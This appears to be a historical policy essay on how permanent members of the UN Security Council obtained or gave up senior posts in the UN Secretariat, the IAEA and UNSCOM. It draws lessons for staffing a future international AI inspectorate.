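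At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the UN Charter, the Soviet Union had asked for the Charter to provide for deputies to the Secretary-General. Ravndal quotes the delegate of Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, who said that the Secretariat's principal officers would be politicians "forming a kind of Cabinet". He argued that deputies would give small and medium powers a place in it. The committee rejected the proposal by 24 votes to 12. Within a year Moscow had obtained a senior post in the Secretariat by private agreement, but it had not given up the idea of the Secretariat as a cabinet.

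### Security Council affairs during the Korean War

The Soviet-led department prepared the Council's meetings, kept its records and wrote background papers. In June 1950 North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council because it would not seat Communist China, so the Council could call for military help to South Korea without a Soviet veto. Konstantin Zinchenko, Sobolev's successor, therefore headed the department that served the Council while the Council organised a war against his country's ally.

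Some Americans later claimed that the Soviet official in this post had seen the UN's war plans and passed them to the enemy. The chain of command makes this very unlikely. In July 1950 the Council asked the United States to name the commander and to report back, so American officers in Tokyo and Washington made the plans. The reports sent to New York went to the Council, where the Soviet delegation could read them without Zinchenko's help. Lie relied on Feller and on Andrew Cordier, his American executive assistant.

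Lie supported the intervention, and the Soviet Union turned against him. It vetoed a second term for him in October 1950, while the United States threatened to veto any other candidate. The General Assembly then extended his term without the Council's recommendation, by 46 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. From February 1951 the Soviet government refused to recognise him as Secretary-General. It addressed its letters to "the Secretariat" and stopped inviting him to its receptions. According to Ravndal, this boycott contributed directly to his decision to resign in November 1952.

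During most of this boycott, a Soviet citizen was formally one of Lie's most senior officials. Zinchenko went home on leave in 1952 and never returned to the job. Moscow did Lie great harm, but it did so through its diplomats, as a permanent member, and could have done the same without a Soviet national in the Secretariat. Holding the post also did not make Moscow more willing to work with him.

### How Lie and Hammarskjöld worked around the appointees

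Lie and his successor, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, accepted the senior officials the permanent members chose, but gave much of the real work to others. They formed informal councils of lower-ranking staff whom they trusted more, and limited the influence of the senior officials they did not want to work with, according to a *Foreign Policy* article on research by Donaldson and Carver, which Emarat Al Youm published in Arabic as *الدول الكبرى تعرقل اختيار الأمين العام للأمم المتحدة بشفافية*. The article doesn't name the officials involved, but some are known from the Congo crisis of 1960.

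In July 1960 the Council sent a UN force to the Congo, which had just become independent from Belgium, and the Soviet Union voted in favour. Moscow soon backed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, while Washington backed his rival, President Joseph Kasavubu. Hammarskjöld ran the operation with a few advisers whom colleagues called the Congo Club. Its central members, Cordier, Ralph Bunche and Heinrich Wieschhoff, were all American citizens. Conor Cruise O'Brien, an Irish diplomat who served the UN in the Congo, wrote in *To Katanga and Back* (1962) that the Soviet under-secretary for political and Security Council affairs, Georgy Arkadev, did not see the Congo telegrams.

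Hammarskjöld had reason to keep them from Arkadev, who might well have shown them to the Soviet mission. But excluding him also gave Moscow a reason to suspect the UN of taking sides. On 5 September Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba. Cordier, who was temporarily in charge of the UN mission in the Congo, closed the airports to all but UN flights and then shut down the national radio station. Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river, but Lumumba could not. Cordier may have wanted only to prevent a civil war, but to Moscow it looked as though an American in UN service had helped Washington's candidate while the UN kept its senior Soviet official uninformed.

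Moscow therefore kept the title but lost most of the access, which gave it a partly justified grievance. Hammarskjöld had a working group he could trust, but it looked partisan to one of the two superpowers. The director of an AI inspectorate who distrusted a deputy would be tempted to bypass the deputy in the same way, and would probably run into the same trouble. The director could also do this only if the rules allowed somebody else to do the work and didn't require the deputy's signature.

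Even a post that seems harmless can have lasting effects. Brian Urquhart, a British official who had been Lie's personal assistant, described an example in *Transcript of Interview of Sir Brian Urquhart* (Weiss, 2000). To give Soviet nationals important posts, the UN put one in charge of its library and archives. Urquhart had spent years asking for a historical section to record the organisation's work as it happened. He said that the Soviet side did not believe in impartial history and that an independent unit would have caused "a huge row", so the UN never created one. He conceded that cost was another objection, and he was recalling events from decades earlier. Still, whoever controls an inspectorate's records influences what later inspectors can compare their measurements with.

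### Shevchenko on instructions from Moscow

Much of what outsiders know about Moscow's dealings with its Under-Secretary-General comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a former adviser to the Soviet foreign minister who headed political and Security Council affairs from 1973. When Moscow called him home in April 1978, he stayed in the United States.

In his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow* (1985), Shevchenko wrote that he swore the UN oath of independence but continued to take orders from the Soviet government. He went regularly to the Soviet mission in New York and read cables from Moscow there. His superiors expected him to use his office to advance Soviet policy. He also wrote that Soviet intelligence officers, including some in his own department, used Secretariat jobs as cover.

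There is good reason to be careful with this account. Shevchenko had passed secrets to the CIA for years before he defected, he depended on the American government for protection, and he was writing for American readers at a tense time in the Cold War. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein argued in *The New Republic* in 1985 that some of the book's spy scenes were invented, while the CIA publicly defended the value of what Shevchenko had told it. That dispute was about his espionage. His account of the UN office is more believable, partly because it described a daily routine that many people could have contradicted, and partly because he was admitting to breaking his own oath.

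Shevchenko's account has some corroboration, though it is uneven. In a May 1985 report on Soviet staff in the Secretariat, the US Senate's intelligence committee estimated that about a quarter of them were intelligence officers, and said that Soviet employees had to hand over part of their UN salaries to their government. The committee relied on American intelligence agencies and also drew on Shevchenko, so its report was not a fully independent check on his account. Court records are firmer evidence. In 1978 an American court convicted two Soviet employees of the Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, of espionage. The convictions prove spying under UN cover, but not that Moscow dictated what the department wrote.

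The case of Vladimir Yakimetz is probably the most useful, because it shows how a government could control an official without sending instructions. Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from Soviet government service. His UN superiors recommended him for a permanent post, but the Secretary-General let his contract run out that December, reasoning that a secondment could not be extended without the lending government's consent. The UN's Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision in 1984. The International Court of Justice let that judgment stand in 1987, although three judges dissented.

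Other Soviet officials at the UN could see that anyone who broke with Moscow would lose their UN job too, however good their work. Moscow kept the post after Shevchenko defected in 1978. Another Soviet diplomat, Mikhail Sytenko, took over his department later that year.

### American loyalty screening

The United States also had a say in which Americans could work anywhere in the Secretariat, not only in the reserved post. Lie had first asked for this himself. From 1946 he sought Washington's help in checking American applicants, but Washington repeatedly refused. In June 1949 Byron Price, the American who had succeeded Hutson as head of administration, explained Lie's position to the US government. According to Ravndal's summary of Price's memorandum, Lie wanted no spies of any nationality, because spying would breach Article 100, and no American communists on the staff, though he accepted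 communists from communist countries.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with an international civil service. In effect, each government's political test applied to its own citizens, so the same opinions would qualify a Russian and disqualify an American. Both the Soviet and American governments could accept the rule, though they agreed with the UN on very little.

Washington accepted an informal exchange of information in September 1949. In 1952, US Senate hearings turned the matter into a public scandal. Some American staff refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination. The witnesses made up about 1 per cent of the Secretariat, but the hearings gave the public the impression that it was full of communist spies. Lie asked a committee of jurists whether he could dismiss staff who had refused to testify, and they said he could. He gave nine employees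 four hours to change their minds. One resigned, and he dismissed the other eight.

On 9 January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which set up investigations of US citizens who worked for the UN or had applied to. The American authorities would send their findings to the Secretary-General, who would decide what to do. Secretary-General Trygve Lie let the FBI interview and fingerprint American staff inside UN headquarters. From June 1953 a loyalty board in Washington gave the Secretary-General its opinion on individual cases.

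This formally left the choice with the Secretary-General, but he would have found it very hard to hire someone whom Washington had called disloyal. Lie's defenders point out that he had already lost Soviet support and needed to keep American support. In April 1953 the General Assembly expressed confidence in his handling of personnel. Ravndal reports that Lie sincerely believed he was strengthening the Secretariat. But he lost the trust of his staff, and one of those he dismissed said he had compromised the integrity of the international civil service. The Administrative Tribunal later awarded compensation to eleven of the dismissed Americans.

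Screening continued until 1986, when an American federal court ruled the order unconstitutional. For more than thirty years, an American in a reserved post had passed a political check by the government whose influence the UN oath was meant to exclude. Vetting controls an official much less than the orders Shevchenko took, because a vetted official can act independently once in the job. But a government that can reject candidates it distrusts has less need to give orders to the ones who remain.

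### Khrushchev's proposal of 1960

On 23 September 1960, less than three weeks after Cordier closed the Congo's airports, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the General Assembly replacing the office of Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. People soon called the scheme the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. The three would have to agree before the Secretariat could act, so each would hold a veto.

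Khrushchev was responding to the real problem that Security Council mandates are often vague, so whoever carries them out has to interpret them. In the Congo, an interpretation had helped one side. He concluded that no individual could be trusted with the job, and told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in 1961 that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. If he was right, a single Secretary-General would always favor one side, and the others could protect themselves only with a veto.

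The proposal would have given Moscow a much broader veto than the one it already had in the Security Council. In July 1960 the Soviet Union could have vetoed the Congo operation but chose not to. Once the force was in place, ending the mandate needed a new Council decision, which the United States could veto. With a three-member leadership, the communist member could have halted the operation in September by withholding agreement to the next order. States would have had to keep consenting to a decision while the secretariat carried it out. Unlike a Council veto, which is public and recorded, a refusal inside a three-person office could also have passed for delay or a disagreement over drafting.

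Hammarskjöld refused to resign. In October 1960 he told the Assembly that the smaller states needed the UN more than the great powers did, and that he would stay as long as they wished. He answered more fully in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, where he traced the idea of an independent international staff back to the League. Manueco-Jenkins, citing the lecture, notes that Article 100 of the Charter follows the League's regulations almost word for word.

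In the lecture, Hammarskjöld mainly replied to the remark about neutral men. He accepted that an international official has sympathies and opinions like anyone else, but said the official must know them and keep them from deciding his official acts. He compared this with what people expect of a judge. He argued that if an official who respects the law and the facts comes into conflict with a government's interests, this is not evidence that he has stopped being neutral.

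This is a good answer to the claim that impartiality is impossible, but a weaker one to the Soviet complaint about the Congo, which did not depend on whether officials could be impartial. Scrupulous advisers can still misjudge how a decision will look to a government that has none of its nationals among them. Hammarskjöld could have included people from more countries among his closest advisers without giving any of them a veto, which is roughly what his successor promised to do.

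Khrushchev's proposal had little chance of adoption. The Charter provides for one Secretary-General, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment. Khrushchev had hoped for support from the newly independent states of Africa and Asia, but most of them did not want an executive that the two blocs could paralyse. Three days before his speech, the Assembly had backed Hammarskjöld's Congo policy by 70 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc abstaining.

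### U Thant's advisers

After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, Moscow could block any successor. It gave up its demand for three equal leaders and bargained for advisers instead. For several weeks diplomats argued over how many advisers there would be, where they would come from and whether the Secretary-General would need their agreement.

The Assembly appointed U Thant of Burma on 3 November, and he settled the matter in his acceptance speech. He said that he would choose a limited number of under-secretaries as principal advisers, including Bunche and Arkadev, and would consult them individually, together or in some other way, as the occasion required. This committed him to asking for their advice but not to following it, and he soon let the group lapse.

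Thant relied mainly on Bunche for political work, and later also on José Rolz-Bennett, a Guatemalan diplomat. Both were under-secretaries for "special political affairs", a title that placed them outside the Soviet-led department and made the workaround of the 1950s part of the official structure. Moscow, which had obtained a promise of consultation and a seat for Arkadev, accepted Thant for a second term in 1966.

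A state's national who takes part in the leadership's discussions can argue, correct mistakes and learn early what is planned, and he may also tell his government. But the others can still decide against him, so he has to persuade somebody if he wants a different result. An official whose signature is required can delay a decision without persuading anyone, by asking for another draft or another month. The Soviet Union demanded this kind of power but in 1961 accepted a place in the discussions instead, and it went on working with the UN. That is some evidence that a great power will settle for less than a veto when the other members hold firm, although compromise was easier for Moscow because it still had its veto in the Security Council.

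Soviet negotiators tried to apply the three-member idea to arms inspection as well. In March 1961, at talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests, they proposed that a council of three should run the planned control organisation in place of a single administrator. One member would be Western, one communist and one neutral, and they would have to act unanimously. The United States and Britain objected that the communist member could then block inspections of Soviet territory. The two sides also disagreed on other points, including how many on-site inspections to allow, and they never set up the organisation. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments, and it created no inspectorate.

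## The IAEA: which departments the nuclear powers lead

The test-ban inspectorate was never created, but the IAEA, founded in 1957, has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s. It is the closest existing precedent for an AI inspectorate. It uses inspections, measurements and records, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the permanent five count as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

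### The heads of the six departments

The IAEA has six departments, each led by a deputy director general. The table lists each department's heads in chronological order, starting in 1964 for safeguards and in the 1990s for the rest.

| Department | Heads |
|---|---|
| Management | David Waller, Janice Dunn Lee, Mary Alice Hayward, Margaret Doane (all United States) |
| Nuclear energy | Victor Mourogov, Yuri Sokolov, Alexander Bychkov, Mikhail Chudakov, Alexey Ferapontov (due in early 2027) (all Russia) |
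| Technical cooperation | Qian Jihui (China), Ana María Cetto (Mexico), Kwaku Aning (Ghana), Dazhu Yang (China), Hua Liu (China) |
| Nuclear safety and security | Zygmund Domaratzki (Canada), Tomihiro Taniguchi (Japan), Denis Flory (France), Juan Carlos Lentijo (Spain), Lydie Evrard (France), Karine Herviou (France) |
| Nuclear sciences and applications | Sueo Machi (Japan), Werner Burkart (Germany), Daud Mohamad (Malaysia), Aldo Malavasi (Brazil), Najat Mokhtar (Morocco) |
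| Safeguards | Allan McKnight (Australia), Rudolf Rometsch (Switzerland), Hans Grümm (Austria), Peter Tempus (Switzerland), Jon Jennekens (Canada), Bruno Pellaud (Switzerland), Pierre Goldschmidt (Belgium), Olli Heinonen (Finland), Herman Nackaerts (Belgium), Tero Varjoranta (Finland), Massimo Aparo (Italy) |

Americans have long led the IAEA's management department, and Soviet or Russian officials its nuclear energy department. American Security Project's *Hon. David B. Waller* dates Waller's tenure in management from 1993 through 2011, and three more Americans followed him. Sources differ on how long Soviet or Russian officials have led nuclear energy. The Insider's *МАГАТЭ назначит замглавы Ростехнадзора* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they have done so for almost all of the agency's 70 years, while Profile's *Замглавы Ростехнадзора Ферапонтов утвержден* (2026) counts from 1982.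 Russia's mission in Vienna calls Soviet or Russian leadership of the department traditional, according to UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026).

China's claim to technical cooperation is much weaker. A Mexican and a Ghanaian ran the department between 2003 and 2015, so two Chinese heads in a row may or may not be the start of a convention. France has supplied three of the last four heads of nuclear safety and security, so its claim to that department is about as strong as China's. Britain has no deputy director general. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists one deputy each from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States on 1 June 2025. According to the same document, nationals of the permanent five held 24 of the 56 posts at director level and above, or 43 per cent, compared with 27 per cent of all filled regular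 professional posts. Nine of the 24 were American.

None of the eleven heads of safeguards came from a nuclear-weapon state. In a confidential 2009 message, WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA148*, the US mission in Vienna called it an "unwritten rule" that the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, did not hold the top safeguards post. Nor did Americans direct any of the department's three operations divisions, which carry out the inspections. The mission was writing only about its own country, but its reason would apply equally to the other four nuclear-weapon states, and the list of heads is consistent with that.

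The rule does not keep nationals of nuclear powers out of every senior post in Safeguards. An American, a Russian and a Frenchman have each directed one of the divisions that design inspection methods, supply instruments and analyse information. The eleven heads all came from Australia, Canada and five European countries, so they did not represent the full range of non-nuclear states. Two of those countries, Belgium and Italy, are widely reported to host American nuclear weapons.

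### The vacancy of 2026

On 16 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, sent the 35 states on the agency's Board of Governors a note proposing three appointments. The Associated Press article *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* reports that he wanted a Russian to head nuclear energy, an American to head management and a North Macedonian to become a director in safeguards. The Russian and American appointments would follow the convention of reserving senior posts for great powers.

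The Russian post was open because the IAEA had suspended Chudakov in September, during an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym. Ferapontov was deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator that has licensed three reactors at Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Ukraine had sanctioned him in 2023. Its foreign ministry said the problem was his involvement in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the plant and bring it under Russian regulation, rather than his citizenship (UNN, *Grossi wants to appoint a Russian official to a senior position*). The ministry also cited the article of the IAEA's Statute that protects staff from outside influence.

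Grossi answered that he was appointing an expert and not a country. But Digges (2026), in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, reports that he also pointed out that a Russian had held the job before, which suggests that nationality was relevant. Greenpeace suspected that Moscow had leverage over him because he was running for UN Secretary-General. The post had gone to Russians long before he was a candidate, so his candidacy isn't needed to explain the appointment, though it may have made refusing harder.

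According to the Russian diplomat Roman Ustinov in Prime's *Устинов оценил назначение Ферапонтова* (2026), some governments questioned the choice in a closed Board session, and others replied that the Director General should be left to make it. Grossi made the appointment under the power the Statute gives the Director General.

The Statute also helps large states. Like the UN Charter, it puts merit first in hiring and then considers geography, but it also requires the IAEA to give "due regard" to members' contributions. The United States was paying about a quarter of the verification budget in 2010, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), so Washington can cite the Statute when it asks for senior jobs, although nothing in the text ties a contributor to a particular post. The agency's rotation policy should make it harder for one country to hold a post for a long time. Scoop's *Cablegate*,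 a US account of the 2009 change of Director General, equates the policy with about seven years' service, but Waller stayed for eighteen years and Chudakov for more than eleven.

### How a safeguards finding reaches the Board

Inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up traces of uranium or plutonium. Laboratories analyse the cloths under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country a sample came from. A group of staff assigned to the state then compares the results with the state's declarations, satellite images and any intelligence governments have supplied. The group's evaluation goes to the director of the operations division, a committee of senior safeguards staff and the deputy director general for safeguards. Most states receive a clean report each year.

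The Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board decides that the state has broken its obligations, it informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Governments therefore make the formal finding through the Board, but they rely heavily on the secretariat's reports.

| Stage | Who handles it | What that person or body can do |
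|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors and their section head | See the evidence first; record an anomaly or let it pass |
| Analysis | Laboratories and information analysts | Delay results; weight one source over another |
| Evaluation | The state's evaluation group and the operations director | Soften the wording; ask for another visit |
| Department | Deputy director general for safeguards | Delay, soften or return the draft |
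| Legal and policy review | Office of Legal Affairs and the Director General's own office | See the draft; change how it describes a breach |
| Report | Director General | Withhold sign-off; choose timing and wording |
| Decision | Board of Governors | Adopt, reject or postpone the finding |

The heads of the other five departments have no formal place in this sequence, but the lawyers do, and the unwritten rule does not cover them. An American, Peri Lynne Johnson, led the Office of Legal Affairs for years, and another, Laura Rockwood, headed its non-proliferation section until 2013. Neither was a deputy director general, but both were more involved in findings than the American who held that rank.

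The Director General's post matters most. The Carnegie Endowment notes that states' willingness to enforce the rules depends partly on the Director General's reports to them. In 2009 French officials and others accused Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian who then held the post, of withholding an annex about Iran's suspected weapons research. He called the accusation baseless. Two years later his Japanese successor, Yukiya Amano, published a long annex on the same subject. The staff had collected more material by then, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable. But everyone in the dispute assumed that the Director General decided what the Board would read.

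Sterling Cole, an American, was the first Director General, from 1957 to 1961. No national of a nuclear-weapon state has held the job since. So the people with the most power over a finding, from the operations directors to the Director General, have come from states that the agency inspects in full.

The nuclear powers have seats on the Board instead. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes how twelve states meeting in 1956 agreed to designate seats for leading nuclear states. Some delegates openly called these "permanent seats", and India's delegate warned of a new "colonial situation". China gained its place through an amendment adopted in 1984. No Board member has a veto, so even a great power has to win votes, but it reads every report and argues over every resolution without needing a national in the safeguards department.

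### What the support posts give

Doane's department handled money, recruitment, administration and information technology, according to *Margaret Doane*, a profile by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), where she had been the senior career official. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* also lists procurement. Control of these functions affects inspections slowly, but the effect can be strong when money is short. On 1 June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years before, partly because the agency had delayed recruitment to save money. Thirty safeguards staff were due to reach retirement age by 2027. Whoever helps decide which vacancies to fill first can strengthen or weaken inspections without seeing a draft report. No public evidence shows an American head of management doing this to affect a finding, and it would have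 been a strange aim, since Washington has usually pressed for more inspection. The safeguards department also keeps its confidential files on a separate network, which limits what someone in charge of the agency's ordinary computer systems can see.

The nuclear energy department advises governments on building and running reactors, particularly governments that have none. Russia's state company Rosatom, where Chudakov had held senior jobs, sells reactors to many of the same governments. An official in his position learns early which countries are serious about nuclear power and what worries them. The post would be commercially useful even if, as Ustinov said, the Russian heads had all worked without any political agenda.

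The head of the technical cooperation department has something closer to patronage. According to NTI, the department provides more than $70 million in equipment, services and training to about 100 countries and territories. Many of them vote in the General Conference, and some sit on the Board. The agency's governing bodies approve the programme, so a Chinese head cannot hand out projects at will, but he deals constantly with governments whose goodwill Beijing values.

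All six deputies also advise the Director General, so each probably hears about plans and quarrels outside his or her own department. It is unclear how much of this reaches their capitals. The US mission clearly had good information in 2009. It tracked jobs held by Americans, as well as any others "of interest to implementation of U.S. policy". Another message, reprinted as *US embassy cables* (2013), described the change of Director General as a once-a-decade chance to reshape the agency, and its subject line referred to American influence there.

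Amano, who was Japanese, gave Washington more than a deputy could have. A week after his election he thanked the Americans for their support and discussed senior appointments with them, according to WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA331*. In a later leaked message, from October 2009, the US ambassador reported Amano as saying that he was firmly on the American side in every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. A government that helps choose the head of an inspectorate may get a sympathetic one even if that person is not its own national.

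### Experts on loan and inspectors refused

Governments also pay for people inside the secretariat, known as cost-free experts, who work under the agency's direction. Many come through national support programmes, which also provide equipment, training and laboratory work for safeguards. The United States started the first programme in 1977, and about twenty other states and the European Commission now have one. The agency gets skills it could not otherwise afford, and the government decides which skills to offer. A cost-free expert who writes the software for reviewing camera footage may affect findings more than a deputy director general in a support post.

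The official nationality figures leave out most of these people, because they count only regular staff on the agency's own budget. Sixteen states, including all of the permanent five, also have arrangements to place junior professional officers in the secretariat, and funded 57 of them in the two years to June 2025. Some regular staff are on secondment from ministries or nuclear institutes and expect to go back, which puts them in much the same position as the Soviet officials at the UN, though few governments have punished disloyalty as Moscow did.

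An inspected state can refuse individual inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse and need not give a reason. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. After a refusal or withdrawal, the agency has to propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

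The right to reject individual inspectors makes states more willing to let inspectors in, since they can keep out anyone they believe to be a spy. But a state can also use it to remove the inspectors who know its programme best, and someone with ten years' experience of one enrichment plant is hard to replace.

### Iran's objections and the great powers' votes

The IAEA has been investigating undeclared nuclear work in Iran since 2003, long enough to compare how governments used the posts they held. Iran has attacked officials mostly for their conduct rather than their nationality. In 2010 it barred two inspectors whom it accused of filing a false report. After the war of June 2025 it accused Grossi, an Argentine, of having given Israel an excuse to attack (The National, *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars*, 2026).

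Nationality did matter among inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors, who diplomats said came from Western countries. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, reportedly French and German, after their governments had criticised it at the Board. Grossi said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had undertaken generally to accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. Iran's quarrel was with governments, but it could bar their nationals from inspecting. It had no comparable power over the American in charge of management, whom it rarely mentioned in its complaints.

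The votes of the three largest powers also varied while their posts stayed the same. The table lists the votes for and against, and the abstentions, on five Board resolutions about Iran.

| Date | What the Board did | Result | United States | Russia | China | Which of the three had a deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in breach | 22–1–12 | For | Abstained | Abstained | United States, Russia |
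| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | For | For | For | United States, Russia |
| November 2011 | Expressed concern about possible weapons work | 32–2–1 | For | For | For | United States, Russia |
| June 2024 | Demanded an explanation of uranium traces | 20–2–12 | For | Against | Against | All three |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in breach | 19–3–11 | For | Against | Against | All three |

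Russia held the nuclear energy post throughout, and at different times it abstained, voted in favour and voted against. China supported the resolutions of 2006 and 2011, when it had no deputy, and opposed those of 2024 and 2025, when it had one. Foreign policy surely explains this better than the post does, because by 2024 Russia and China were much closer to Iran and on far worse terms with the United States. A government can also oppose a resolution while accepting the inspectors' measurements. Still, any effect the posts had on the votes was too small to see next to that of foreign policy.

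American behaviour points the same way. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was looking for material that could help remove him, even though an American had by then headed the agency's management department for eleven years. After 2015 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of the nuclear deal. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 despite these reports and the presence of an American deputy director general. His main complaint was about the deal's terms, so he was not exactly rejecting the reports.

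Since 2022 the Board has adopted resolutions demanding that Russia give the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant back to Ukraine. Russia has not complied, but having a Russian deputy in the secretariat did not stop the Board from adopting them. Critics such as Alexander Nikitin of the environmental group Bellona, whom Digges quotes, accuse the agency of "practical non-intervention" over Russian attacks. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the head of Rosatom complained in September 2026 that the agency only recorded attacks on nuclear plants and would not name the culprits, by which he meant Ukraine. Since both sides object to the agency's caution, it is poor evidence of Russian influence.

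The dispute in Iran is now about access, and no distribution of senior posts would help with that. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (RTTNews, *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran's declared stock included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

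### The nuclear powers are barely inspected

The agency verifies nuclear activities principally in states without nuclear weapons (Rauf 2019, *The IAEA*). Under separate agreements, the permanent five offer civilian sites for inspection, and the agency visits a few of them. Their weapons programmes are outside the safeguards system. An American head of safeguards would therefore almost never have to decide whether the United States had broken its obligations.

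The nuclear powers have therefore given up very little by leaving the findings posts to others. The United States could accept the unwritten rule knowing that the inspectors would spend their time in other countries, and that it would usually want the same answers they did. An AI inspectorate, however, would spend much of its time in American and Chinese data centres and laboratories. Each government would have strong reasons to want its own national working on the findings about it, and even stronger reasons to keep the other's national from doing so.

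The IAEA is also an imperfect guide to choosing a neutral head for an AI inspectorate. A Finn or a Belgian in charge of safeguards comes from a country that accepts full inspection and knows what it is like. Someone from a country with no advanced AI industry would be judging obligations that hardly affect that country. The United States and China might be reassured that such a person had no stake in the outcome, or might doubt that he or she understood the work. No great power has yet had to accept a foreign IAEA official's judgement on the programmes it most wants to protect.

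## The American deputy in the UN's Iraq inspectorate

Americans have stayed out of the top safeguards post at the IAEA, but an American was always second-in-command of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the inspectorate that the Security Council set up to disarm Iraq. The Council created it in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme. Under Resolution 687, which created UNSCOM, the embargo on Iraqi oil would last until Iraq had given up these weapons. A clean report would therefore have been worth billions of dollars to Iraq and the countries that hoped to trade with it.

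### Four American deputies

| Period | Executive chairman | Deputy executive chairman |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 to February 1992 | Rolf Ekeus (Sweden) | Robert Gallucci |
| 1992 to 1993 | Rolf Ekeus | Pierce Corden and Michael Newlin, for some months each |
| October 1993 to July 1997 | Rolf Ekeus | Charles Duelfer |
| July 1997 to mid-1999 | Richard Butler (Australia) | Charles Duelfer |
| Mid-1999 to early 2000 | None | Charles Duelfer, in charge |

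All four deputies came from the American government. In a memoir quoted by SourceWatch, Richard Clarke, then a State Department official, wrote that while UNSCOM was still being planned, he had asked Gallucci to be "the top American". In *Robert Gallucci*, an oral history for Yale University, Gallucci told Sutterlin (1998) that he had helped draft resolution 687 and that Washington then put him forward as deputy. Ekeus was also Washington's first choice for chairman.

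UN disarmament officials wanted a geographically balanced commission. They and Gallucci agreed that 21 commissioners from different countries would oversee the work and Ekeus would choose the people who did it. Expertise was the main criterion for inspectors, and Gallucci did not recall anyone considering regional balance.

The deputies remained close to their government. Gallucci kept his American security clearances and salary, and described himself as "assigned" to the UN rather than on secondment. Duelfer was on secondment from the State Department. Ekeus, the chairman, interviewed him and chose him from several candidates Washington had offered.

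### The deputy's influence on findings

The deputy did not control the staff. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin 2000), Duelfer said that Ekeus dealt with people directly rather than through his deputy. Duelfer explained to Ekeus what parts of the American government really wanted. He also negotiated with Iraqi officials, who valued him as a senior American they could talk to when Washington refused to talk to them. He interviewed Iraqis who had left the country, and he signed requests to governments for experts when the chairman was away. Deputies also spoke publicly about findings. *UN Official Foresees Long-Term Monitoring of Iraq* (Holmes 1991) reports that in October 1991 Gallucci described three nuclear weapons programmes that Iraq had denied having.

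Gallucci once used the position to get an adverse finding to the Security Council. In 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay, another American, learned that Iraq had secretly irradiated fuel in a reactor the agency was already inspecting, and had extracted a few grams of plutonium. Kay faxed this to both Gallucci and IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Gallucci telephoned the agency on a Friday, and the official he reached thought the agency would probably do nothing. On Monday, with Ekeus away, Gallucci wrote a note explaining why the matter was serious and showed it to Ronald Spiers, an American Under-Secretary-General who had once run the State Department's intelligence bureau. Spiers told him to give the note to the Secretary-General, who reported the matter to the Council.

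The evidence was sound and the Council needed to have it. But by Gallucci's own account, it reached the Council through three Americans, two of them former colleagues, while the responsible agency was inclined not to pursue it. A weaker finding that suited Washington could have reached the Council the same way.

In June 1995 the deputy, Duelfer, lost an argument over a report. Iraq had told Ekeus that it would "satisfy" him on biological weapons if his next report was favourable on chemical weapons and missiles. Ekeus accepted a fairly positive text. Duelfer and others objected, partly because a former head of Iraqi military intelligence had told them in February that Iraq was still hiding things, but the report went out. Iraq admitted in July to having had an offensive biological programme, and more came out in August, when President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected.

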